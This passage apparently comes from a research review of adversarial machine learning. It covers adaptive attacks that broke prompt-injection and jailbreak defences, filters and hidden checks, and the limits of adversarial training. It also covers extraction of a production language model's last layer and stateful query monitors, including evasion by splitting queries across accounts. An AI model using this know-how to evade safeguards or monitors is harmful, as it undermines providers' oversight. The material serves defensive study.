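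Another defence compared the model's scores for an image before and after random noise was added, on the assumption that altered images are more sensitive to noise. Its designers reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks. The retest produced altered images that reacted to noise much as ordinary images do, and the defence detected none of them.

In a third case, the software applied an exponential function and then a logarithm, which cancelled out and left the model's answers unchanged but made its gradients numerically unstable. The defence failed once the retesters removed these steps. A fourth defence used so much randomness that it mislabelled unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time when it classified them repeatedly.

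All but one of the teams behind the defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the remaining team didn't reply. Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, so the failure of all 13 doesn't give a failure rate for the whole field. They also say that some of these ideas might increase robustness in another form. No single attack would have defeated all 13, and they conclude that nobody can automate adaptive testing. Someone has to work out how each new defence might fail, which makes good testing slow.

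### The same mistakes with language models

Early tests of language-model defences had the same faults as early tests of image defences. When Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) wrote *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, they knew of no earlier study that had tried adaptive attacks on defences against indirect prompt injection, in which the malicious instructions come from material the agent reads rather than from what the user types.

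Researchers tested eight defences against instructions planted in the text a model reads. Three were detectors, and four changed that text, for instance by adding a warning about planted instructions or repeating the user's request at the end. The eighth trained the model further on examples in which it had ignored an attack. On an assistant built on Vicuna-7B, a small open model, planted instructions succeeded in 56% of cases without any defence and in 12% after the further training. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded in more than 50% of cases against all eight. A detector that had caught 61% of the original attacks caught only 1% of the adapted ones on this assistant, and 10% on another built on a small Llama model.

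The Llama assistant had resisted the original attacks much better, with a success rate of 9% before the researchers added any defence. Adaptive attacks also raised its rate above 50%. The increase doesn't show that the defences made the assistant easier to attack, because the original attacks used plain instructions, while the adaptive ones used text optimised by a program, which would presumably have worked better on the undefended assistant too. The study was fairly small, with 100 test cases, and it gave the attacker white-box access to both the assistant and the defence, which an outsider doesn't have when the model is hosted.

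*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) retested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It used automated attacks, several of which needed only the model's answers, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

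| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or markers added to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | MELON | 95% |
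| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

These rates come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to tell which defence is best. The automated attacks on the filters also received each filter's confidence score after every attempt, which a real service might withhold.

The defences that relied on training had learned the attacks in their training data too specifically (overfitting). MetaSecAlign let through 2% of the attacks in a standard static test but 96% of the adapted ones. In most machine learning, a model that has partly memorised its training examples is still useful because new cases usually resemble old ones, but an attacker can look for cases that don't. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with a new attack.

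The filters are neural networks too, so they failed for the same reason as the image detectors of 2017. They also face a difficulty that image detectors don't, because many of the successful injections read like ordinary office notices. A filter strict enough to stop them would also block a lot of legitimate text.

On a selection of the tasks and defences, an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. The comparison somewhat favours the humans because it pools the efforts of hundreds of people, but it suggests that a defence can withstand a good automated attack and still fail soon after release.

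### Defences that depend on a secret

MELON and Data Sentinel assume that the attacker doesn't know about a hidden check. MELON runs the model twice, once with the user's real request and once with an unrelated request to summarise the material the model has read. If the model tries to take the same action both times, the material probably caused the action, and MELON raises an alarm. In tests with a Llama model, even attacks designed without any knowledge of MELON succeeded 76% of the time, and those designed with full knowledge of it succeeded 95% of the time.

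Security engineers have long followed Kerckhoffs' principle, which holds that a system should remain secure when the attacker knows how it works. In encryption, for example, the method is public and only the key is secret. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret in a machine learning defence if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each query meet both conditions. A fixed random number added to every output doesn't, because an attacker who knows roughly what the output should be can subtract that from the actual output to estimate the number.

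The weights of a hosted model are a poor secret by this standard, because replacing them means training or adapting the model again, which can be very expensive. An attacker can also learn part of the weights by querying the model, and can often attack without them by using a substitute model. Hosting makes attacks harder, but a defence that works only while outsiders know nothing about the model may not work for long.

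### The exception: adversarial training

The five main retests from 2017 to 2025 covered 52 cases, counting a defence once for each study that tested it. They confirmed the designers' own figures in only two cases, both of them defences from ICLR 2018 that used a form of adversarial training. One had a reported accuracy of only about 15% under small changes to the input. The other, the method of Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under changes about twice as large.

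Their method follows the min-max expression directly. At each step of training, the computer searches for the change to each image that most increases the current model's loss, then adjusts the weights so that the model labels the changed image correctly. Because the search is repeated at every step, the attack changes as the model changes, whereas a model trained on a fixed collection of attacks only has to learn to resist those attacks.

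This works only if the search inside the loop comes close to the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues tested this by starting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended in many different places but at very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. They could not rule out rare changes to an image that raise the loss much more but that such a search misses, so they had strong evidence for the method but no proof. They also found that a network must be considerably larger to resist attacks than to classify ordinary images well.

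Adversarial training gives a weak defence when its search for attacks is weak. This is why combining it with thermometer encoding or k-Winners-Take-All gave worse results than using it alone. Both degraded the gradients that the search relied on, so the models learned to resist only attacks that were already failing.

The current scores come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image classifiers that resist attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's entries with ordinary classifiers in July 2026. The table gives the most robust model for each image collection. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Colour values run from 0 to 255.

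| Images | Largest change to any colour value | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on unaltered images | Best ordinary model on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

The first model of this kind reached 46% on CIFAR-10 in 2017, and progress since then has been real but slow. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. An attacker can still turn about a fifth of the best model's correct answers on CIFAR-10 into wrong ones, and about two fifths on CIFAR-100.

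Making a model resistant to attack also lowers its accuracy on ordinary images. The table exaggerates this loss because its best ordinary models often have a different design from the resistant ones. When Bunzel compared each entry on the leaderboard with an ordinary model of the same or a similar design, the average loss was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. A company that sells image recognition would notice a loss of that size every day, but might never notice an attack.

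RobustBench's leaderboard scores come from AutoAttack, a standard set of four attack methods that create new altered images for each model but don't otherwise adapt to it. Designers could therefore overfit their defences to AutoAttack, as others did to older attacks. To limit this risk, RobustBench restricts the kinds of model it accepts and invites researchers to submit better attacks, then shows the lowest accuracy anyone has found. The scores are best read as upper limits, and they hold only for changes of the stated type and size. A model trained to resist small pixel changes may have little resistance to other kinds of attack.

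Nobody has yet achieved the same for language models. The search inside the loop is quick for images because pixel values can change gradually, but words can't, and small differences in wording have large, unpredictable effects. Nasr and colleagues describe one common attack that needs 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise a string of 20 tokens. Repeating that search for every training example would be impractical, so designers use precomputed attacks or ones that need less computation. Defences built this way gave little protection in the retests.

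### Does a defence have to withstand an unlimited attacker?

A reasonable objection is that no real attacker has unlimited resources. The retests gave attackers a lot of computing power and, in some cases, complete access to the model. Someone attacking a commercial service pays for each query, sees only the model's answers and may lose the account.

Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether a defence works, not how much effort it takes to break. Computer security separates these questions too, so that a test measures the strength of the defence rather than the tester's resources. The attacker in such a test can use unlimited effort but must stay within the limits the designers claim to resist. If they claim to resist changes of up to 8 in any colour value, an attack that changes a value by 20 doesn't refute them.

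A defence can legitimately be called secure if breaking it takes enough effort. Breaking good encryption would take more computation than anyone can perform. The defences in these retests are far easier to break, and Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure in this sense if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours. Attacks also take less effort as methods improve, and only the first attacker has to do all the work if the result can be reused. Anyone could copy the strings that broke GPT-3.5's rules, for example.

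Some of the evidence comes from less powerful attackers. Participants in the human competition had only limited information about the defences and limited feedback, but they still found successful attacks in every case.

The objection has some force for a company deciding what to install. Withholding scores made the attacks by Ilyas and colleagues need far more queries, and some attackers will give up when an attack takes more effort. Systems that watch for suspicious series of queries also aim to make attacks harder to carry out or easier to notice. But a designer who relies on this added effort should say so, and should measure it against an attacker who is trying to reduce it. Nasr and colleagues themselves consider filters worth using as part of a larger defence, because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

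## Why does protection against one kind of attack not extend to others?

Designers choose which alterations a defence should withstand, but an attacker can use others. RobustBench's CIFAR-10 scores, for example, hold only if no colour value changes by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. They don't cover attacks that rotate the picture or change a few pixels a lot. Training a model against one kind of alteration usually gives it some resistance to similar kinds but little to very different ones, and occasionally makes it more vulnerable to the very different ones.

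### How researchers set limits on an attack

Most limits use one of three distances between the original image and the altered one. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value. The L1 distance is the total of all the changes, ignoring whether they are up or down. The L2 distance is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For a small grey image of 100 pixels, they work out as follows:

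| Alteration | L∞ (largest change) | L1 (total change) | L2 (Euclidean length) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel changes by 2 | 2 | 200 | 20 |
| Four pixels change by 25 | 25 | 100 | 50 |
| One pixel changes by 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Changing every pixel slightly is the smallest of these three alterations by L∞ and L2 distance, but the largest by L1. A model that resists every change with an L∞ distance of up to 4 will therefore resist this alteration, but may fail against the other two. A model that resists every change with an L1 distance of up to 100 will resist those two, but may fail against this one.

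Some alterations that people barely notice are large by all three distances. If a photograph of a striped shirt moves sideways by the width of one stripe, black pixels turn white and white ones black, but it still shows the same shirt. Researchers therefore limit such changes in other ways. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) allow rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels. A colour shift replaces each colour with a similar one, so that a red car becomes slightly orange, and researchers limit how far any colour may move. An elastic warp moves each point of the picture a little, as if the picture were printed on rubber and stretched unevenly, and researchers limit how far any point may move.

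An attacker can also change a small area as much as they like, for example with a printed sticker. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) studied such patches and found that existing defences against adversarial attacks did not deal with them adequately.

A defence is designed to resist one of these sets of alterations. Adversarial training covers only the set S in the min-max expression of Mądry and colleagues. Some researchers say a model trained this way has "overfitted" if it fails against a different kind of change. Tramèr and Boneh consider that somewhat unfair, because the model does what its designers trained it to do. Certificates have the same restriction, since each proof covers a stated set.

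### A problem in which no model can resist both attacks

Making S larger doesn't always protect a model against more kinds of attack. Tramèr and Boneh constructed a simple classification problem in which resisting one kind of change makes a model vulnerable to another.

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The classifier's inputs are one strong feature, which equals y with a fixed probability p₀ (say 95%), and d weak features. Each weak feature is normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d for a constant α. With α = 2 and d = 10,000, η is only 0.02, so a single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label. But the sum of all the weak features has a mean of +200 or −200 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label about 98% of the time.

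Now suppose there are two possible attacks:

- The spread-out attack may change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.04 in the example. It moves the mean of each weak feature from 0.02 to −0.02, which reverses their combined evidence, but it can hardly affect a strong feature of size 1.
- The concentrated attack may make a total change of up to 2. This is enough to turn the strong feature from +1 to −1, but it could change the sum of the weak features by only 2, which is negligible compared with 200.

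A classifier that relies on the strong feature resists the spread-out attack and fails against the concentrated one. A classifier that adds up the weak features does the opposite. To show that no cleverer classifier can escape the conflict, Tramèr and Boneh compare what the classifier sees in two cases:

| True label | Attack | Strong feature suggests | Weak features suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | Spread-out | +1 | −1 |
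| −1 | Concentrated | +1 | −1 |

After the attacks, the inputs in the two rows follow the same probability distribution, so no classifier can tell them apart. Whether it answers +1 or −1, it is right in one case and wrong in the other. The same argument applies to the other two cases. The classifier's accuracies under the two attacks therefore add up to exactly 100%, or to at most 100% if the attacker can find stronger attacks within the same limits. A model that is right 90% of the time under one attack can be right at most 10% of the time under the other. A model that always answers +1 gets 50% under both, and no model has a better average.

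Tramèr and Boneh also prove a weaker version for small pixel changes combined with rotations and shifts. In that case, the conflict is nearly complete if the attacker can move the strong feature to enough different positions.

Real images are much more complicated than this, and may contain features that survive both kinds of attack. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that such results do not necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. But the theorem does show that a trade-off can come from the data, in which case a larger network or a better training method will not remove it.

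### Training against several kinds at once

To see whether real data behaves similarly, Tramèr and Boneh trained MNIST digit classifiers against L∞, L1 and L2 changes, first separately and then together. In the joint training shown here, the model learned from whichever of the three attacks increased its error most on each image. The table gives the percentage of test images that each model labelled correctly.

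| Trained against | Under L∞ attacks | Under L1 attacks | Under L2 attacks | Under all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 91.1 | 12.1 | 11.3 | 6.8 |
| L1 only | 0.0 | 78.5 | 50.6 | 0.0 |
| L2 only | 0.4 | 68.0 | 71.8 | 0.4 |
| All three | 71.7 | 62.6 | 56.0 | 52.4 |

An image counts in the last column only if the model labels it correctly under all three attacks. If the three kinds of robustness did not conflict, one model could match the best figure for each attack and score up to 71.8% there. Joint training reached 52.4%, or 49.9% when the model learned from all three attacks on every image.

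Part of this shortfall comes from hidden gradients. Most pixels in an MNIST image are completely black, so a model can resist small changes to every pixel by ignoring any value below a threshold. But this also leaves the L1 and L2 attacks used in training with no gradient to follow, so the model only appears to resist them. Attacks that need no gradients revealed the weakness. The figure of about 50% therefore reflects a failure of the training method as well as a conflict between the goals, and a better method might improve it.

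On CIFAR-10, the loss was much smaller. Models trained separately against each attack were right on 71.0% of images under L∞ attacks and 66.2% under L1 attacks. A model trained against both was right under both attacks on 61.1% of images, about five percentage points below the highest possible figure of 66.2%. Joint training therefore reduced robustness, but the two kinds of robustness did not conflict completely, as they do in the theorem.

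Training also takes longer with every kind of attack added, and the attacker can mix the kinds. For example, an attacker might apply half the permitted rotation and half the permitted pixel change to the same image. On MNIST, a model trained against both classified 83.8% of images correctly when the attacker had to choose one or the other, but only 62.6% when the attacker could blend them. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0%. Blending L∞ and L1 changes reduced accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%.

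### Why a good average can hide a bad worst case

Suppose a model labels 70 of 100 images correctly under one attack and 60 under another. Its average accuracy is 65%, but that doesn't show how many images are safe from both attacks. The model mislabels 30 images under the first attack and 40 under the second. If the 30 are all among the 40, 60 images are safe from both. If the two groups don't overlap, 70 images are vulnerable to at least one attack, and only 30 are safe from both.

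If a model's accuracies under two attacks are a and b, the share of images that are safe from both is at least a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of a and b. Researchers call this share the union accuracy, because it covers the union of the two sets of alterations. *S2O* (2026), a paper on adversarial training, points out that union accuracy can never be higher than the accuracy under the most damaging single attack.

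Average accuracy across attacks is a poor measure of robustness when the attacker can choose which attack to use. The MNIST model trained only against L1 changes averages 43% accuracy across the three attacks, but for every test image, at least one of the attacks makes the model answer wrongly.

### Tests with unfamiliar attacks

The designer in these examples knows which attacks to expect, but in practice attackers invent new ones. For example, advertisers have altered pixels in their ads to get past ad blockers trained on earlier ads.

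Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, measured how far protection carries over from one type of attack to another. They used 32 attacks, drawn from five types at several sizes each: L∞, L1, L2, elastic warps, and changes to an image's JPEG-compressed form. They trained classifiers of ordinary photographs against each type and tested every classifier against all 32 attacks.

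Training models against strong elastic warps generally made them better at resisting strong warps but worse at resisting everything else. Training against L2 changes was a better general choice than the more popular L∞ training, because it gave slightly lower accuracy under L∞ attacks but higher accuracy under all the other types. Comparing a weak version of one attack with a strong version of another can make protection seem to carry over when it doesn't. Kang and colleagues showed that they could make two of their attack types look unusually strong just by choosing mismatched sizes.

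The first version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) added attacks that use artificial fog, snow and a striped noise pattern. In each attack, a program adjusts the effect until the model makes a mistake. Random versions of these effects did little harm. Each score compares a model's accuracy under an attack with that of a model trained specifically against that attack, and a score of 100 means the two are equally accurate. The last column of the table averages the scores for six kinds of attack that none of these models was trained on.

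| Training | Score against L∞ attacks | Average score against six unfamiliar kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞ changes of up to 4 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞ changes of up to 32 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2 changes of up to 2,400 | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L∞ changes of up to 16 and L2 changes of up to 4,800 | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Adversarial training clearly helped against attacks the models had not been trained on. But beyond a certain point, training harder against L∞ changes made the models worse at resisting other attacks. A test with L∞ attacks alone would have shown only the improvement. Joint training took twice as much computation as L2 training and gave almost no extra protection.

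The paper's 2023 version, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, replaced most of the attacks and reported plain accuracy. Its main score is the average accuracy under eight of its 19 attacks, including artificial wood grain, snow, pixelation and overlaid coloured shapes. A standard network trained against L∞ changes was right on 38.9% of images under an L∞ attack, but on only 10.0% on average under the eight. The best model listed was DINOv2, a large general-purpose image model from Meta that had no adversarial training. It averaged only 27.7% under the eight attacks and scored 15.3% under the L∞ attack. A smaller model with L∞ training averaged 25.8% under the eight, so both better general training and adversarial training seem to help.

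### Known attacks and possible attacks

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) puts these different tests into one framework by comparing the set of attacks that can occur with the set that the defender knows about and can use in training. If the two sets are the same, the defender has full knowledge, as in the joint training by Tramèr and Boneh. With partial knowledge, the defender knows only some of the possible attacks. With no knowledge, the sets do not overlap, for example if the defender prepares for invisible pixel changes and the attacker uses only stickers. Partial knowledge is usually the realistic case for a public service, because known attacks remain available to attackers while new ones appear.

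The researchers tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, or 180 attacks in all. No model had trained on more than a small part of this set. As in the earlier benchmark, they compared each model with a specialist:

score = 100 × (model's accuracy under the attack) / (accuracy of a model trained against that attack)

The highest average score was 67.76, but the highest worst-case score, which is a model's score on the attack that lowers it most, was 3.30. Since the specialist can't be more than 100% accurate, the model with that worst-case score labelled at most 3.3% of images correctly under that attack, while random guessing among ten classes would get 10%. A model can do worse than guessing because the attacker steers it away from the right answer.

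This test is severe because some of the attacks were far stronger than anything the models were meant to resist. L2 attacks went up to 2.5, for instance, while the models trained against L2 changes had been trained on sizes of only about 0.5. Comparing each model with a specialist corrects for the difficulty of an attack, but such attacks are still stronger than those the models were designed to resist. On the other hand, the worst-case score lets the attacker choose only one attack for the whole collection of images. An attacker who could choose a different one for each image would do at least as well.

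Attacks that move pixels were generally the hardest to resist. The best score against elastic warps was 38.48, and it did not come from the models with the highest overall averages. The model with the highest average was trained on L∞, L1 and L2 changes and was right on 88.87% of unaltered images. The model with the highest worst-case score was trained on changes limited by a neural network's estimate of how different two pictures look to people, and was right on only 72.47%. In further experiments with this kind of training, longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score, and larger networks often did worse than smaller ones. Both results suggest that a model can become too specialised in the attacks it has seen.

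### What has improved since 2025

Worst-case accuracy is still poor when the list of attacks is long, but researchers have found ways to improve it. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) builds on the mathematical result that the difference between a model's losses under two attacks can't be much greater than the sum of the distances by which the attacks move its raw scores for each class. The method therefore adds a penalty during training when an altered image produces very different scores from the original. A version that needs less computation uses random noise instead of an attack. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that models labelled correctly under one known attack and 11 unfamiliar ones.

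| Training | Under the known attack | Average over 12 attacks | Under all 12 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 attacks | 70.0 | 44.3 | 0.1 |
| L2 attacks, with penalty | 70.3 | 48.9 | 5.9 |
| L∞ attacks | 51.0 | 48.7 | 1.3 |
| L∞ attacks, with noise penalty | 40.6 | 51.6 | 8.4 |

The last column is the union accuracy, which can be far lower than the average. The model trained against L2 attacks averages 44% accuracy, but an attacker who can choose among 12 attacks can make it fail on all but one image in a thousand. The penalties raise union accuracy considerably in relative terms, but it stays below the 10% expected from guessing.

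Results are much better with fewer kinds of attack. With a stronger penalty, a model trained only against L2 attacks correctly classified 31.3% of images under every one of four attacks, three of which were not used in its training. Without the penalty, the figure was 1.2%. The penalty lowered accuracy on unaltered images by less than two percentage points, but training took about twice as long.

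A provider could also update a model whenever somebody publishes a new attack, but training on the new attack can undo earlier protection. After Dai and colleagues trained their L2-resistant model against an attack that shifts pixels, its accuracy under L2 attacks fell from 69.7% to 45.5%. With the penalty, it fell only from 69.8% to 62.2%. Updating a model in this way for three new attacks took about 27 hours, including the original training, and gave a union accuracy of 34.9%. Training from scratch on all four attacks took 61 hours and reached 37.4%. Updates shorten the time a new attack works, but they help only once the provider knows about the attack.

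Other recent work improves protection against several kinds of attack known in advance. In *Robust CurveMoE*, Zhang and Wang (2026) give parts of a network several alternative versions, each suited to a different kind of change, and train the network to choose among them for each image. Under L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together, its accuracy was higher than that of the best method they compared it with, by 2.37 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and 2.13 points on a 100-class set of photographs. *S2O* also reports a record union accuracy for the same three kinds of attack on CIFAR-10. Neither result shows how well these defences work against a new kind of attack.

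Even among the three standard distances, testing with only one can be misleading. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten RobustBench models and found that their average accuracy was 12.3 percentage points lower when averaged over several distances than under L∞ attacks alone, and 23.5 points lower under the worst distance. Models trained against L∞ changes were consistently weakest against L1 attacks.

Some tests described as "unseen" are easier than they sound. *Generalist++* (2025) reports better results than other training methods on images with unfamiliar corruptions, but nobody had optimised those corruptions to fool the model. Although robustness to bad weather or a poor camera is valuable, it isn't evidence that a model will withstand someone looking for its mistakes. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) covers 23 kinds of change on six datasets, yet its adversarial changes all use L1,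 L2 or L∞ limits.

### Hidden triggers and text

Defences against backdoors can also depend on assumptions about the form of the attack, and an attacker can choose a form that doesn't fit them. For example, a defender might search a model for a small patch that changes its answer on almost any image. That would suit the road-sign backdoor of Gu and colleagues, whose trigger was a sticker. But a trigger can also be a faint pattern across the whole image or a slight warp, which a search restricted to small patches would probably miss.

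*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) tested whether protection against some text attacks extends to others, using a spam filter based on BERT, a small language model. The researchers altered 10% of the spam messages in the training data, by inserting extra characters and by inserting invisible ones, and retrained the filter. Against unfamiliar attacks of a similar kind, such as altered spacing or substituted words, it was at most 2.3 percentage points worse than a filter trained on the full range of attacks, and sometimes slightly better. It did not give sufficient protection against attacks that change how a computer encodes the characters. The researchers call this protection "class-bounded" because it extends to new attacks of a familiar kind but not reliably to other kinds.

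Filters for today's language models have an even larger range of inputs to cover. A user can put the same forbidden request into another language, a table, a piece of code, a picture or a recording. A filter trained on English sentences may recognise some of these versions, but testing it on English doesn't show which ones. Designers of image defences can specify the changes they promise to cover, such as all those that alter each colour value by at most 8, but nobody has a comparable measure for all the ways of expressing the same request.

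## Can a service protect its model by limiting answers and watching queries?

Unlike a provider that releases its model's weights, one that hosts the model can decide how much information each answer contains and record every query. Neither measure depends on guessing which words or pixels an attacker will change, so a provider might hope they will work against attacks nobody has foreseen. Limiting answers has stopped some attacks and made others harder. Systems that look for suspicious series of queries have mostly failed against attackers who adapt to them. Neither measure prevents a competitor from training a model on the answers a service sells.

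### Rounding and withholding scores

The extraction attacks of 2016 exploited very precise answers. Amazon returned confidence scores with 16 significant digits, and BigML returned them to five decimal places. Tramèr and colleagues repeated several of their attacks with rounded scores to see whether this would help protect the models.

| Model under attack | Effect of rounding the scores |
|---|---|
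| Logistic regression with several classes | None at 4 or 5 decimal places. At 2 or 3 places the copy was less accurate, but still far better than one made from labels alone |
| Classification trees | Severe for most trees at 3 or 4 places. Two trees remained fully exposed until the scores had only 2 places |
| Regression trees | None |

Rounding the scores adds small errors to the equations an attacker uses to find the weights of a logistic regression, so the copy is slightly inaccurate. In a decision tree, the attacker uses the scores to tell apart the leaves, the end points that store the tree's predictions. Rounding can give two leaves the same score, and the attacker then confuses them. Regression trees predict a quantity such as a price, and in the ones the researchers tested, every leaf held a different value, so the prediction itself identified the leaf. A provider could round the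 predictions too, but paying customers would then get less accurate answers.

BigML let customers leave some entries in a query blank, and it listed the entries that its decision tree had used. This allowed attackers to copy a tree trained on tax data with 29,609 queries instead of 101,057. A provider can refuse incomplete queries, but customers with incomplete records would then get no answer.

The strictest limit is to return only the label. For the regression models, a near-perfect copy then needed 50 to 100 times as many queries. The last column of the table uses Amazon's price at the time, $0.0001 per prediction.

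| Model under attack | Average queries, with labels only | Agreement with the original | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model with two classes | 827 | Over 99% | $0.08 |
| Support-vector machine with a curved boundary | 2,050 | Over 99% | $0.21 |
| Logistic regression with several classes | 26,000 | Over 99.9% | $2.60 |
| Small neural network | 108,200 | 99.2% | $10.82 |

A hundredfold increase would only raise the cost of the original attack from a few cents to a few dollars. But the models attacked were small, and the cost rose steeply with complexity. The researchers could not tell whether making an even better copy of the neural network would cost less than paying to use the service.

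Withholding scores doesn't fully hide the training data either. Early membership inference attacks relied on scores, but later ones need only labels. They alter a record until its label changes, which tends to take a larger alteration if the model was trained on that record. Measuring this takes many queries per record, so withholding scores still slows the attacker down. Language models may be better protected. In the classification by Zhou and colleagues, membership inference against language models requires token probabilities, and none of the representative studies they list tried it on a commercial service. Withholding those probabilities therefore probably helps, but only a method such as differential privacy limits the leak regardless of what the interface returns.

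### One layer of a commercial language model

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that a detailed interface could also expose exact weights of a commercial language model. With OpenAI's permission, they recovered the last layer of two of its smaller models, ada and babbage, for less than $20.

The last layer computes z = Wg, where g is a list of h internal numbers, W is a matrix of weights with l rows and h columns, and z is a list of scores, one for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary. In one version of Meta's LLaMA, h is 4,096 and l is 32,000. Because h is much smaller than l, the score lists for all possible inputs lie in an h-dimensional part of an l-dimensional space. An attacker with enough complete lists can therefore work out h, and also W, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

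No service handed out complete lists. However, OpenAI and Google reported the probabilities of the likeliest tokens and also let customers raise or lower the score of any token, for instance to discourage a particular word. Together, these features revealed enough to reconstruct the lists. The costs for four of the models were as follows:

| OpenAI model | Cost of finding h | Cost of the whole layer |
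|---|---|---|
| ada | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The researchers chose not to recover the layer from the two GPT-3.5 models, to keep those weights secure. They told the affected companies about the weakness, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Another team discovered the same weakness at about the same time, so attackers could presumably have found it too.

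Each remedy takes something away from customers. If a provider removed adjustable scores, developers would lose a way to control a model's wording. The provider could instead let them ban tokens outright, which would still prevent the attack. It could also refuse to adjust scores and report probabilities in the same request, but this is a weaker measure because the attack would still work at about ten times the cost. Adding enough random noise to the scores would prevent the attack but make the scores less useful.

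Limiting the interface succeeded here, although the threat was modest. The attack recovered a single layer, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it to the other layers, which are nonlinear. They also saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer.

### Imitation needs only the text

A competitor seldom needs a model's exact weights. It can collect a service's answers and train its own model to produce similar ones, which researchers call distillation. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A provider can hinder exact extraction by withholding precise numbers that most customers don't need, but it can't prevent imitation the same way, because imitation needs only the text that customers pay for.

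Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier finding that imitation copies mostly a model's style and little of its factual knowledge or ability, and conclude that this limits the threat to the leading models. But the operators of recent copying campaigns have collected worked reasoning and long programming tasks, which are much closer to the abilities they want, so the earlier finding may no longer apply.

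### How a stateful defence works

An attacker who wants to fool a hosted image classifier usually submits hundreds or thousands of slight variants of one picture. Honest users rarely do this, so stateful defences try to detect it. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) break these systems into their parts in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks*.

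When a picture arrives, a feature extractor reduces it to a short description that should change little if the picture changes little. A similarity test compares this description with those of earlier pictures, which the system keeps in a query store. If the similarity exceeds a set threshold, the system takes some action, such as refusing to answer. Otherwise it passes the picture to the classifier. In either case, it adds the new description to the store.

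The earliest and best-known designs make different choices at each step:

| Part | OSD (2020) | Blacklight (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature extractor | A neural network trained to recognise similar images | Short codes (hashes) computed from segments of the image after coarsening its pixel values |
| Query store | Separate for each account | Shared by all accounts |
| Similarity test | Average distance to the 50 nearest earlier queries | Share of codes that differ from those of the nearest earlier query |
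| Action | Bans the account | Refuses the query |

OSD needs about 50 similar queries from one account to recognise an attack, so anyone who can open new accounts can avoid detection by spreading the queries among them. In tests by Feng and colleagues, six kinds of attack beat OSD 98% to 100% of the time, using 2 to 21 accounts each. A provider could ban accounts after fewer similar queries, but analysis by OSD's designers suggests that this would ban far more honest users by mistake.

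Blacklight assumes that an attacker can create as many accounts as they like. It keeps everyone's queries in a shared store and compares each new query with them, so the number of accounts doesn't matter. It refuses queries instead of banning accounts, because an attacker can easily replace a banned account. The store has limited space, so the system empties it about once a day. Blacklight calculates that an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years to complete even the fastest successful attack.

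Carlini and colleagues warn that storing users' queries in a common pool can create significant privacy risks. For instance, a refusal might reveal that someone else had recently submitted a nearly identical picture. Honest users could also trigger refusals for one another by submitting the same popular photograph.

### The retest of four stateful defences

Feng and colleagues tested Blacklight, OSD, PIHA and IIoT-SDA. PIHA also uses a shared store but describes images differently. IIoT-SDA protects a malware detector for industrial devices and keeps a separate store for each account. The table covers the three defences that refuse queries and compares the success rates of six existing attacks before and after the researchers adapted them.

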